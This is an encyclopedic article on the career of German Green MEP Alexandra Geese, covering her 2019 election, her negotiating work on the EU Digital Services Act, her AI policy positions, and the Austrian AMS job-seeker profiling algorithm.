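# Alexandra Geese: the career of a German Green Member of the European Parliament

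## From conference interpreter to Member of the European Parliament

Alexandra Geese is a German politician from the Green party, Alliance 90/The Greens, and has been a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) since July 2019. The Parliament is the European Union's directly elected chamber and makes EU law jointly with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Geese belongs to Greens/EFA, the Parliament's group of Green and regionalist parties, and is its specialist in digital policy. The Parliament's page on her, *Alexandra Geese*, lists her as a full member of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE), the Committee on Women's Rights and Gender Equality (FEMM) and the Special Committee on the European Democracy Shield (EUDS). Before her election she was a conference interpreter, and for the last few years of that career the Parliament was one of her clients.

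### Education and interpreting

Geese was born in Lippstadt in 1968 and grew up in Bonn, then the capital of West Germany. After leaving school she moved to Italy, where she lived for 22 years. According to *Vitae*, the short CV on her website, she took three degrees alongside her work: a bachelor's in political science from the University of Bologna, a master's in social sciences with a focus on migration from Ca' Foscari University in Venice, and a master's in conference interpreting from the University of Applied Sciences in Cologne. A 2022 biography from EIGE, the EU's institute for gender equality, instead calls the Bologna degree "Cultural Studies and Human Rights", while *Bewerbung* ("application"; Geese, 2023), her letter seeking a place on the list for a second term, again calls it political science.

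She was a freelance interpreter who worked from English, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as well as her native German. She began interpreting for the Parliament in 2014 or 2015. In *Bewerbung*, her first application for a European candidacy, Geese (2018) gave the date as 2014 in her personal details, but in the accompanying letter, written for a conference in November 2018, she mentioned three years, which points to 2015. She continued to interpret full-time until 2019.

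### Party work in Bonn and North Rhine-Westphalia

Geese's politics go back to Bonn in the early 1980s, when the new Green party was making its first appearances in the capital. At 13 she joined a peace demonstration on the Hofgarten lawn, and at 17 she went to Wackersdorf in Bavaria to protest against a planned reprocessing plant for nuclear fuel. Shortly after her election, she told the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a foundation close to the party, that Petra Kelly, one of the party's founders, was the first young woman she had as a political role model, and that she had considered herself a Green ever since (*Meet Alexandra Geese*, 2019).

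In Italy, Geese campaigned outside party politics for women, migrants and refugees, and founded and ran an alternative childcare project. She did not join the Greens until 2010, when she returned to Bonn and immediately became a board member of the party's district association. She stayed on the board until 2014 and served as spokesperson, the German Greens' title for a branch chair, in 2013/14. She then worked in the North Rhine-Westphalia party's working groups on media and the internet, refugees and migration, and Europe, which develop the state party's policy on those subjects.

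All of this was local or regional. Geese wrote in 2018 that federal party bodies had not been an option for her for a long time, and her application mentions no elected public office. She had been a party member for eight years when she asked the federal party to nominate her for the European Parliament.

### The candidacy of November 2018

In European elections, a German party can run separate state lists or a single national list. The Christian Democrats (CDU) run state lists, while the Greens run a national one. Voters choose a party and cannot change the order of its candidates, so a candidate's chances depend on their place on the list and the party's national result. The Greens chose the candidates for their 2019 list at a delegate conference in Leipzig from 9 to 11 November 2018.

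The party's federal board had drafted the procedure a week earlier, in Die Grünen's *Wahlordnung zur Aufstellung der Bundesliste zu den Europawahlen 2019* (2018). Under this draft, delegates first vote electronically on the places on the list, which is formally only a test of opinion. A secret written vote on the complete list follows, open only to delegates who have the right to vote under German electoral law and can prove their identity.

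The list could have up to 40 places. Only women could stand for the odd-numbered places, while anyone could stand for the even-numbered ones. On the Saturday, the delegates were to fill places one at a time. A candidate needed more than half of the valid votes to win, and anyone with less than 10 percent dropped out. If nobody won after two rounds, the top two candidates went to a run-off. On the Sunday, the delegates voted in blocks of up to five places, starting with the women's places. Contenders for the top two places had more time to present themselves. Every other candidate had six minutes to speak and up to four to answer a maximum of three written questions, drawn by lot.

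Ten minutes is not much time for an applicant whom most delegates have never met, so endorsements help. A *Votum* is the formal backing of one part of the party for an applicant. State associations award them, as do the federal working groups (*Bundesarbeitsgemeinschaften*, or BAG), the national counterparts of the state groups in which Geese had worked. Under the draft rules, anyone who was legally eligible and registered in time could stand without a *Votum*, which was only a recommendation to the delegates.

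State parties rank their endorsements. Grüne NRW's *Votenvergabe zur Bundestagsliste 2024*, which concerns a later national election, shows the usual form, with two numbered series in each district, one under the women's quota and one open. Applicants have to win endorsements in a vote. Minutes of Grüne Düsseldorf from 2021 record that even the only contender for a first women's endorsement had to present herself, take questions and stand for election. The state party in North Rhine-Westphalia awarded its endorsements for the European list at a conference in June 2018, as another applicant mentions in Die Grünen's *Bewerbung*.

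Geese held two endorsements. One was the second women's endorsement from the party in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, and the other came from the federal working group on media and the internet. Terry Reintke, who had sat in the Parliament since 2014, listed four in *Bewerbung* (Reintke, 2018), from the same state party, two federal working groups and the party's federal women's council. Reintke took place 3 on the list, and Geese took place 17, which the rules reserved for a woman.

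### What she asked for

Her written application is almost entirely about digital policy. It opens with the benefits she expected from digital technology, including cleaner air in cities, better links for rural areas and large changes in education and medicine. But she objected that rich white men from Silicon Valley had so far directed the change, and wrote that Europe needed to develop its own digital technology to keep its democratic, social, ecological and feminist values.

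Later in the letter, Geese described Facebook and Google as private, for-profit spaces where a growing share of political opinion forms and where content that provokes anger gets more exposure than sober reporting. She held that far-right movements gain from this and that women and people who are not white get pushed out of the debate. At this stage she proposed only a general remedy, a social consensus on the balance between free expression and protection from hate speech and false information, with clear rules against discrimination. She did not say what a platform would have to do differently or who would decide where the balance lies, which are the hard parts of any such law.

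She was a little more concrete about algorithms. She argued that an automated system can disadvantage people without their noticing, because they see only a computer-calculated category that looks objective. Her example was software planned for Austrian job centres. She also wrote that women make up only about 20 percent of the technology industry and see fewer online advertisements for management jobs. She demanded effective European oversight of algorithms (*Algorithmenaufsicht*) to prevent discrimination by automated decisions, but did not specify in the letter whether this meant a new authority or new duties for existing ones.

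Geese expected automation to change work deeply and wanted fair taxation, with digital companies finally paying their share, to finance the transition. She said the money should support a decent basic income guarantee and training at every age, and proposed citizens' forums where people could outline the future they want.

Geese gave two reasons for doing this in Brussels rather than Berlin, one legal and one about bargaining power. First, competition law, the single market, data protection and research funding all come together at EU level. Second, no member state can stand up to the American companies alone, but the European market is too important for those companies to give up. She put that market at 550 million people, although the EU had about 512 million inhabitants at the time. The difference does not affect her argument, whose weak point is the assumption that the member states will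 want the same thing.

Geese also cited Jan Philipp Albrecht as a model. Albrecht, a German Green MEP, had led the Parliament's negotiations on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's 2016 privacy law. She said the law had set standards worldwide and that she wanted to continue that tradition "with new accents". Her appeal was well timed, because Albrecht had left the Parliament earlier in 2018 to become a minister in the state of Schleswig-Holstein and the German Greens needed someone to take over his subject.

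### The election of 2019

Geese's 17th place on the list was risky. At the 2014 European election, the Greens had won 10.7 percent of the German vote and 11 seats, and the same result in 2019 would have left her six places short. Instead, the party nearly doubled its result. Bundeswahlleiterin's *2019 European Election* (2019), the German Federal Returning Officer's press release on the final result, gives the Greens 20.5 percent and 21 of the 96 German seats, second only to the CDU. Turnout rose from 48.1 to 61.4 percent. Bundeswahlleiterin's *Arbeitstabellen für die Europawahl 2019* records 7,677,071 votes for the Greens. At roughly one seat per percentage point, Geese needed the party to win 16 or 17 percent, so its result was a few points more than she needed.

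The Bundeswahlleiterin's *Alphabetical list of all elected candidates* confirms her place. The 21 successful Greens were 11 women and 10 men, alternating down the list, consistent with the rule on odd-numbered places. Only six had sat in the outgoing Parliament. Geese was one of the 15 newcomers but, unlike most new members, she had already spent years listening to Parliament's proceedings.

### How the Parliament works, and her first seats

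The right to propose EU laws belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and not to the European Parliament. The Parliament and the Council then each draft amendments, and under the ordinary procedure a proposal becomes law only if both approve the same text. Bundeswahlleiter (2019), in a statement before the election, said that the Parliament has this decisive role beside the Council in 75 percent of EU legislative procedures. The Parliament also confirms each new Commission and takes part in setting the EU budget.

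MEPs sit by political group rather than by country. In 2019 a group needed at least 25 members from at least a quarter of the member states, and Bundeswahlleiterin's *Europawahl 2019* records seven groups in the new chamber. The list of new members that Greens/EFA published after the election includes the German Greens, Austrian and Belgian Greens, and three members of the Czech Pirate Party. No group is close to a majority, so every law needs a coalition of several groups, which can change from law to law.

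Most of the work happens in committees. When a proposal arrives, the committee responsible appoints a rapporteur, the MEP who drafts its position and leads the negotiation. Each of the other groups can name a shadow rapporteur to negotiate for it. The rapporteur and shadows meet, usually behind closed doors, and trade amendments until they have a text that can win a majority. The groups' coordinators, who speak for them in the committee and organise their work there, share out the posts. Minutes of the European Parliament (2019) from that September list the nomination of rapporteurs among the first agenda items for the coordinators of the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO).

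Once the Parliament and the Council each have a position, they meet with the Commission in a trilogue, a closed negotiation on the final wording. The rapporteur leads for the Parliament, and the shadow rapporteurs sit in. Any deal then goes back to the Council and the full Parliament for a vote. A shadow rapporteur from a smaller group can supply votes the rapporteur needs and ask for something in return, but cannot dictate terms. Geese had watched this process as an interpreter. She told the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung that she knew the procedures and the stages at which she could make a difference, and that even fairly small parties can have influence in this Parliament if they combine clear positions with a willingness to compromise.

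In her first term, from 2019 to 2024, Geese was a full member of two committees. Greens/EFA's *Alexandra Geese* (2023), her page on the group's website, lists these as the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and the Committee on Budgets. It also lists her as a substitute on the Committee on Regional Development, where she could speak and table amendments but could vote only in place of an absent full member from her group. The page also places her on the Parliament's delegations for relations with Iraq and with China.

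IMCO was the natural committee for what she had promised in Leipzig because it usually handles rules for companies that sell or provide services across the single market, including online platforms. The committee's chair, Petra De Sutter, was a Belgian Green, which helped a little; European Interest lists her among the chairs of the new term. The budget seat matched aims that Geese had not mentioned in her 2018 application. By September 2019 she was also calling for easier access to EU funds for small projects and for gender budgeting, which means planning and checking public spending by its effects on women and men.

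## Negotiating the Digital Services Act, 2020–2022

Geese's main legislative work in her first term was on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on the duties of online platforms. Since 2000, an EU directive on electronic commerce had protected platforms from liability for users' illegal posts if they did not know about them or removed them quickly once they did. The DSA keeps that protection and adds duties about how platforms run their services, such as giving reasons when they delete a post, handling complaints, labelling advertisements and explaining how they rank content.

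The heaviest duties fall on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists Meta, X, Google, TikTok, Zalando and Pornhub among the companies in this tier, nearly half of which are not American. The Commission supervises them itself and can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover.

### From the 2020 resolution to the law

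In October 2020, Parliament used its right under the EU treaties to ask the Commission to propose a law, through an own-initiative report from the internal market committee (IMCO). Geese was the report's shadow rapporteur for the Greens/EFA, which made her the group's negotiator. The resolution called for an ambitious reform of the e-commerce rules that would preserve their core, including the ban on forcing platforms to monitor everything users post. When the Commission published its proposal on 15 December 2020, it wrote that it had analysed Parliament's suggestions. It is hard to tell how much they influenced the proposal, because the Commission had already committed to updating the rules.

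Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat, became rapporteur for the law, and Geese was again shadow rapporteur. IMCO adopted its report on 14 December 2021, and the full Parliament settled its position on 20 January 2022. According to European Sources Online, the Council had settled its position in November 2021, the negotiators reached a deal on 23 April 2022, and Parliament approved it on 5 July. The law has applied to all platforms since 17 February 2024.

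After the committee vote, Geese's website carried *Digital Services Act* (Greens/EFA, 2021), an article-by-article list of what her group had won and lost. The group was describing its own successes, but it was frank about its defeats, and most of the list is easy to check against the adopted text (Council of the EU, 2022). Article numbers below are those of the final law unless otherwise stated.

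### Advertising based on personal data

Geese's group, Greens/EFA, wanted to ban what it calls surveillance advertising, which platforms target using data about people's behaviour and interests, but it never had the votes. Paul Tang's *Broad support for strictly regulating tracking ads* describes a Tracking-free Ads Coalition founded by 19 MEPs from four groups, including Greens/EFA. The Markup's *Is Momentum Shifting Toward a Ban on Behavioral Advertising* (2022) reported that the coalition's push for a total ban failed. According to Greens/EFA, the centre-right majority in the committee was even trying to lower the existing standard of data protection.

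The case against a ban on targeted advertising was partly about small businesses. In *Statement Ahead of the European Parliament's Plenary Vote*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Mueller called it the most effective low-cost marketing available to businesses online. He added that European data protection law already regulated targeted advertising strictly and that the DSA was never meant for such a ban.

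The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) inserted a sentence into the preamble saying that a company may approach users again after a reasonable time, even if they have refused consent. The EPP and the liberal Renew Europe group also tried to let platforms withhold trade secrets from their transparency reports. Alexandre de Streel, one of the experts who had advised the committee, took a middle position. He told The Markup that better enforcement of existing privacy law and a ban on manipulative consent screens would take Europe in the right direction.

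Geese said the current market does not serve small firms well. In *The Parliamentary View* (2021), an interview with eco, the German internet industry's association, she argued that rethinking advertising technology and forcing large services to work with others would break up the concentration of revenue in a few companies and create openings for smaller European ones. This is a reasonable argument about who earns money from advertising, but it does not answer Mueller's point that a shop buying advertisements may have to pay more to find the same customers. Neither Geese nor Mueller gave figures.

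Fortune (2022) reported that MEPs in plenary voted overwhelmingly to stop platforms from using sensitive data to target advertisements, but did not adopt a far-left amendment for an outright ban. They also voted to abolish "tracking walls", which keep people out of a service unless they accept tracking, by 329 to 303 with 60 abstentions.

In the trilogue, negotiators kept the two narrower bans but dropped the rule on tracking walls. Article 26(3) forbids platforms to show advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation. Article 28(2) forbids profiled advertising to anyone the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor, although under Article 28(3) the platform need not collect more data to find out. Parliament had also wanted platforms to tell users all the parameters behind an advertisement, but Article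 26(1) requires only the "main" ones.

This is much less than Geese wanted. Both bans apply only to online platforms, so they do not cover a newspaper's website, for example. On those platforms, however, the sensitive-data ban is strict. Pinsent Masons' *‘Rigid’ guidelines impact online platform advertising* reports that the EU's data protection board considers the ban to apply even when a user has given explicit consent.

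CDT's *Joint Statement against Xs Sensitive Ads Targeting* (2025) describes how campaign groups searched X's public advertising archive and found major brands and public institutions apparently targeting people by political opinion, religion or health, despite the Act's restrictions on such targeting. *The DSA’s Blind Spot*, an audit that ran paired fake accounts of a minor and an adult on TikTok, points out that the ban on profiled advertising to minors does not cover paid influencer partnerships or brands' own promotional posts, because the law's definition of an advertisement excludes them.

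### Recommender systems

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or products each user sees. The Commission had proposed requiring only the largest platforms to be transparent about these systems. Greens/EFA wanted the requirement to cover all platforms, and largely succeeded. Article 27 requires every platform bigger than a small business to explain in its terms and conditions the main criteria its system uses and why some count more than others.

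Greens/EFA was less happy with the details. The committee had let companies protect trade secrets in these explanations, which the group said essentially emptied the article of meaning. The trilogue removed that exception from the final Article 27, an improvement from Geese's point of view, but kept the limit to "main parameters".

Her group also lost its most ambitious demand when Renew and the EPP rejected a proposal to let users organise their timeline with another provider's recommender system. Instead, Article 38 obliges the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, but users have to select it themselves. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green on the same committee, complained in Greens/EFA's *European Parliament votes on constitution for the internet* (2022) that personalised ranking remained the default. In the same press release,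 Geese called Parliament's position strong and hoped that researchers' work on recommender systems would later help lawmakers write rules based on evidence.

### Risk assessment and access to data

Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. Article 35 requires the platforms to reduce those risks with reasonable and effective measures, and Article 37 requires them to pay for an independent audit.

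Geese's group had pushed for the risk assessments to cover the design of a service as well as its misuse, and for companies to carry them out before launching something new. Article 34 includes both demands, although the second applies only to functions likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The article also covers recommender systems, advertising systems and the amplification of content. The proposed duty to send regulators the supporting documents became a duty to keep them for three years and hand them over on request. Another Green demand, to include environmental risks, had already failed in committee.

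The companies still describe their own risks and choose from measures that Article 35 says they "may" take. Outsiders need data to challenge their account, which is why Article 40 mattered so much to Geese.

Under Article 40(4), researchers approved by a national regulator can obtain internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. In committee, Greens/EFA had counted two big victories on access. One removed trade secrets as a ground for refusing it, and the other opened the data to approved non-profit organisations. The trilogue weakened both. Article 40(5) lets a platform ask for a change to a request that would endanger confidential information, "in particular trade secrets". The platform must offer an alternative, and the regulator decides within 15 days, so the platform cannot block a request on its own. Only people affiliated with a research organisation can now receive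 internal data. Other non-profits can use Article 40(12), which covers data already public on the platform.

In July 2022, Geese announced in Greens/EFA's *Digital Services Act* (2022) that researchers and non-governmental organisations would get access to the platforms' data. That was true, but many of those organisations got a much more limited right than the one she had negotiated in Parliament.

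### The amendment on pornography sites

Parltrack, a database of the Parliament's work, lists 384 DSA amendments under Geese's name, most of them tabled with colleagues. The number is a poor measure of her influence, because every signatory gets equal credit, whoever wrote the text, and groups table many amendments as negotiating positions that they expect to be rejected. Negotiators then merge the remaining amendments into compromises, so the final text may reflect rejected amendments and omit adopted ones.

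The Greens' Amendment 1014 was the basis for Parliament's ban on "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users into a choice. The ban became Article 25 of the final law, but it exempts practices already covered by data protection or consumer law, so it does not cover most cookie banners. Amendment 1521, also from the Greens, supplied all of Parliament's Article 24b, on pornography sites, but the final law does not include that article.

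The website of Geese, who was the group's negotiator, listed Article 24b among the group's successes. The article would have applied to platforms used mainly for user-uploaded pornography. Uploaders would have had to verify an email address and a mobile phone number. The platforms would also have had to employ trained human moderators and provide a special procedure for people to report that they appeared in an image without their consent.

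The law professors McGlynn and Woods made the case for victims, drawing on an opinion they had written for HateAid, a German counselling service for victims of online abuse. In a survey covering Australia, New Zealand and the UK, one in three participants had experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse. Victims reported long delays in getting material removed, or no answer at all. Registration would make uploading slightly more troublesome and give police a contact to pursue. The lack of such a contact is among the reasons given for weak enforcement. HateAid called the rules a milestone.

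The European Sex Workers Rights Alliance (2021) fully supported the moderators and the reporting procedure but objected to collecting uploaders' phone numbers. It warned that people who needed to stay anonymous, or had no phone of their own, would have to rely on intermediaries and lose independence. It added that some would simply buy a SIM card for the purpose, and that registration would not prevent abuse. The alliance's *Letter of concern regarding Digital Services Act (DSA) amendment* also raised the danger of data breaches. Geese's own group was divided over the measure. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate who sat in Greens/EFA, called the collection of all uploaders' numbers a red line, and the Pirate MEPs ended up opposing Parliament's whole package.

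McGlynn and Woods replied that the site would not publish the number and that people could register a business phone. This addresses public exposure but not leaks, which may be the greater danger for a sex worker. The objection that abusers can buy a SIM card too is also strong, although a small obstacle may still stop some impulsive uploads.

During the trilogue, a compromise paper from the Commission's staff, *Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2022), marked Article 24b as deleted. After the deal, Greis reported in *EU agrees on new rules for the Internet* (2022) that the negotiators had agreed to the deletion. It removed the provisions for moderators and the reporting procedure, which even the sex workers' alliance had supported.

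Large pornography sites therefore fall under the general rules. McGlynn and Woods had expected Article 24b to set a minimum standard and spare regulators arguments about whether a site's risk assessment was good enough. The quality of these assessments is now disputed. MLex's *Porn platforms’ risk assessments under EU digital law fall short, report says* (2026) describes a review by the Digital Intimacy Coalition, a network that includes sex workers and digital rights activists. According to the review, Pornhub, Stripchat and XVideos did not fully meet any of its nine criteria, and their assessments did not properly account for gender-based violence.

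### Does ranking by engagement spread hate?

Most of these demands rest on Geese's view that ranking posts by engagement spreads hate and disinformation and so helps the far right. Platforms favour posts that make people click, reply or share, which posts that provoke fear and anger do well. In a 2025 essay for the website ProMarket, Geese also wrote that during the German election campaign X had boosted the far-right AfD and the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance (BSW) and suppressed the Social Democrats and Greens.

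Her evidence on Germany is an audit of X by Tabia Tanzin Prama and colleagues. In the chart she reproduces, posts from AfD and BSW take up a much greater share of users' default feeds than posts from the moderate parties, although AfD and BSW posted less. The chart cannot show whether X favoured these parties deliberately or their posts attracted more reactions. It places BSW on the far left, so the advantage was not limited to the far right.

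Experiments can provide better evidence of causation. Smitha Milli and colleagues, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), had about 800 Twitter users rate posts from their own feeds in February 2023. The engagement algorithm had chosen some of the posts, and a purely chronological feed would have shown the others. Among political posts, 62 percent of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed. Hostility to the other political side appeared in 46 percent, compared with 38 percent. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. These results support Geese on anger and hostility, though both were also common in the chronological feed.

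The evidence on disinformation supports Geese less. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. Uncivil content fell on Facebook, as Geese would expect, but content from untrustworthy sources rose by about two thirds. The switch had no significant effect on polarisation. Meta was taking temporary measures against misinformation during part of that period, so its normal algorithm might have done worse.

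*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, gives some support to the link to the right. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on several issues, and became about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise the policy issues that matter most to Republicans. Their party allegiance did not change, and switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable opposite effect. The experiment covered one platform in one country, and its findings about American conservatives may not apply to the AfD. Geese's claim is well supported for hostility and plausible for the right on X, but too broad to apply to every platform that ranks by engagement.

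### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In 2021 Geese's group proposed an independent EU agency to supervise the largest platforms, with fines of up to 10 percent of turnover. It argued that the Commission was a political body and that the companies would lobby it heavily. Parliament rejected both the agency and the proposed fines.

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first final decision on a breach of the DSA. According to *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026), X had sold its blue "verified" tick without meaningful identity checks (Article 25), kept a defective public archive of advertisements (Article 39) and denied researchers effective access to public data (Article 40(12)). Geese's group had fought for stronger rules in all three areas. X, its sister company xAI and Elon Musk have challenged the decision in court.

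On the same day, TikTok avoided a fine over its own advertising archive by accepting binding commitments. The Commission has also reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over researchers' access to data, and against TikTok over addictive design. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X's AI tool Grok and the spread of manipulated sexual images, and extended its case on X's recommender systems. In March, according to PYMNTS's *EU Charges Major Adult Platforms Over Child Safety Failures* (2026), EU regulators accused Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos of failing to keep minors out.

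The EU's General Court has also upheld the law in its first big legal test, rejecting Amazon's argument that the whole regime for very large platforms violated its fundamental rights. Peers explains that the judges accepted that Article 38 limits Amazon's freedom of expression, but found the limit proportionate because the company only has to offer one recommender option without profiling and can keep its profiled one. The weakness that van Sparrentak had criticised in 2022 was thus part of the court's reason for upholding the article. Amazon has appealed.

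Geese thinks the law is good but that the Commission is too timid in enforcing it. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation interview *Digital sovereignty is not achieved by copying existing data-hungry and polarising platform models*, she said that only the Commission's political will to enforce it was missing. The Commission can fairly answer that large companies contest almost every step, and that a decision overturned in court would do more harm than a late one. But that is a weaker excuse for the delay on illegal content and disinformation, the questions she cares about most. The Commission opened its first case against X in December 2023, and by 20 February 2026 it had not reached even a preliminary finding on either question in that case.

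## Artificial intelligence, the EU budget and the group leadership, 2019–2024

Alongside her work on the Digital Services Act (DSA), Geese wrote the internal market committee's (IMCO) opinion on AI ethics in 2020 and was her group's coordinator in AIDA, the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age, from 2020 to 2022. Neither role involved drafting binding law, because an opinion is one committee's advice to another and a special committee can only investigate and recommend.

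### The 2020 opinion on AI ethics

In 2020 the Committee on Legal Affairs drafted a resolution asking the Commission for a law on AI. Seven other committees sent opinions. Geese wrote the opinion for IMCO, which adopted it on 7 July by 39 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. The five members who voted against or abstained all belonged to the nationalist Identity and Democracy group.

The opinion covered any "algorithmic system" aimed at consumers in the EU, including simple rule-based software, wherever the company was located. Legal duties would increase with the risk. Systems in the lowest category would face no new duties, but this category would exclude any that might harm people, infringe their rights or affect their access to public benefits. Consumers would have a right to an understandable explanation and to know how to reach a human who could change a decision. IMCO also wanted a European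 supervisory board made up of national authorities.

In the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), which contains both texts, the legal affairs committee copied much of this almost word for word but weakened several points. It replaced the sliding scale with a fixed list, and a system counted as high-risk only if both its sector and its use were listed. IMCO had suggested giving independent researchers, media and civil society access to data, but the resolution mentioned only national authorities. A right to switch off personalisation where possible became a right to know whether and how one could do so. The resolution also covered facial recognition, which the opinion had not mentioned, and accepted its use by public authorities within limits on purpose and time.

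Parliament adopted the resolution on 20 October 2020 by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), the resolution left coordination to the Commission or other EU bodies instead of the separate board IMCO had wanted. The Commission cited the resolution in the preamble to its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

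AIDA finished its work in 2022, after 18 months of inquiries. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial intelligence* reports that in its recommendations the committee called the imbalance in favour of dominant platforms a systemic risk to democracy, which is close to what Geese had argued since 2018. The committee also wanted public debate to focus on AI's "enormous potential" to complement humans, an emphasis quite different from hers. The recommendations were a compromise between all the groups.

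### AI for machines and AI for people

In the 2021 interview with eco, Geese distinguished AI that runs machines from AI that evaluates people. She wanted large investments in European know-how and companies for the first, because it makes industry more efficient and helps protect the climate, and clear limits on the second, because it is prone to error and discrimination.

The Commission's draft did not go far enough for Geese. She argued that any system that evaluates people or influences their access to resources needs regular review, because a self-learning system can change after its approval. She also argued that civil society has to take part, because the people whom AI disadvantages most are the least involved in developing it. She called for a general ban on automated facial recognition in public, citing China as an example of the technology's totalitarian potential.

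Her last objection was that the draft overlooked applications that pose a high risk to society but not to individuals. She gave no example in the interview, but social media is one. Ranking an angry post higher does little harm to one user but may change a public debate when done for millions.

The distinction between machines and people works better for deciding what to fund than for deciding what to restrict. Software that reads X-rays assesses people, but most patients would probably want it if it worked. An error in software that runs machines, such as a power grid's control system, could cut power to a hospital. Geese also said that discrimination always arises when machines evaluate people, which is a stronger claim than she needs. Human officials discriminate too, so it is more useful to compare the software with the officials whose judgement it guides or replaces.

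### The Austrian job-centre algorithm

Geese's example in 2018 had been software that Austria's public employment service (AMS) planned to use to predict job seekers' chances of finding work. Allhutter (2021) explains in *Ein Algorithmus für Arbeitslosigkeit* that the software used statistics from past years to sort people into three groups, with different resources for training. AMS told its clients that the inputs were sex, age, citizenship, education, previous occupation, health restrictions, care duties and four years of employment history. According to Allhutter, care duties counted only for women.

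The developers published one version of the formula in 2018. It is a logistic regression, in which each trait adds to or subtracts from a total and a standard curve converts the total into a probability. The reference case, an Austrian man under 30 with no health impairment, starts with a total of 0.10. Being a woman subtracts 0.14, having care duties 0.15, having a health impairment 0.67, and being 50 or older 0.70.

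| Person, otherwise identical | Total | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
| Man under 30 | 0.10 | 52% |
| Woman under 30 | −0.04 | 49% |
| Woman under 30 with care duties | −0.19 | 45% |
| Man aged 50 or older | −0.60 | 35% |

People with a predicted chance above 66 percent of at least three months' work within the next seven months went into the top group. Those with less than a 25 percent chance of six months' work within two years went into the bottom group. AMS intended to concentrate its training budget on the middle group.

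Geese had written that the algorithm automatically gave women and people with care duties minus points. Kocher (2021), Austria's labour minister, told the Austrian parliament that the system did not award points for personal data. He was right that it had no points table, but its negative weights had much the same effect on a woman's score. A lower score did not always mean less help, because someone who dropped from the top group to the middle got better access to training. Those who dropped from the middle group to the bottom got less help, and in this formula age and health affected the score far more than sex did.

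AMS's spokesperson responded to critics by telling Gress, a journalist at the weekly Jungle World, that the algorithm reflects the real situation on the labour market. AMS added in a leaflet that the system makes existing discrimination visible and that women would continue to receive a disproportionate share of support. AMS (2019) also described the computed chance as a "second opinion" for advisers, who should compare it with their own impression of a client's motivation and informal skills.

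If employers have treated older applicants unfairly, an accurate model will predict poor chances for them, and a training budget that follows the model will add to their disadvantage. The extra support for women is a better defence than accuracy, because it can offset this effect. The score is only a "second opinion" if busy advisers actually overrule the computer when they disagree with it. A study by the Austrian Academy of Sciences (ÖAW) found far-reaching consequences for job seekers and staff, although the score was supposed to be only an additional aid. It recommended public consultations and rights of access and objection for those affected, which is similar to what Geese was asking for in 2021.

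In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system. According to a later judgment of the country's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023), the authority found no adequate legal basis for it. The authority also could not rule out that some decisions would rest entirely on the profile, because only internal guidelines left the final decision to the advisers.

The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban, the case went to the Supreme Administrative Court, and the lower court then lifted the ban again, more than five years after the authority had issued it. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the victory came too late, because AMS had had to delete the data and the project was over. The case was about data protection, so the courts did not decide whether the scores treated women or older people unfairly.

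### The AI Act

Geese did not negotiate the AI Act for her group. Its shadow rapporteurs were Kim van Sparrentak in IMCO and Sergey Lagodinsky, another German Green, in the civil liberties committee (Greens/EFA, 2024). Parltrack's *297 Amendments of Alexandra GEESE related to 2021/0106(COD)* shows which amendments she signed in June 2022, but as with the DSA, their number does not measure her influence. The comparison below is with the Act as adopted in 2024, before the 2026 changes.

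Geese's clearest defeat was on facial recognition. The Commission had proposed banning police from identifying people remotely and in real time in public places, except to search for victims, prevent attacks or other threats to life, or find suspects in serious crimes. Her Amendment 470 would have removed these exceptions. Amendment 551 also called for a ban on identifying people afterwards from recordings, a practice described in another of her amendments as a "surveillance time machine".

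Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023) reports that Parliament voted that June for a complete ban on biometric mass surveillance in public spaces. But the member states insisted on exceptions, and the final law lets the police use real-time identification for a list of purposes similar to the Commission's. Lagodinsky admitted that the protections could have been stronger.

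The two sides disagree about whether narrow exceptions will stay narrow. Geese argued in 2021 that anything short of a general ban leaves a "gateway" open for abuse, and police looking for one missing child do have to scan the faces of everyone who walks past. Supporters of the exceptions can reply that a judge or independent authority has to approve the searches, and that a total ban would deny the police the technology even when a child's life depends on it.

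Amendment 571, which she signed, would have banned AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or determines whether authorities deny, reduce or reclaim their benefits. The final Act is again milder. It classifies both uses as high-risk, so companies and authorities can use such systems if they meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Software like the Austrian algorithm would probably count as high-risk. The ban on AI credit scoring would have been drastic, since lenders have to judge borrowers somehow and the amendment includes no explanation of why a bank employee would be fairer.

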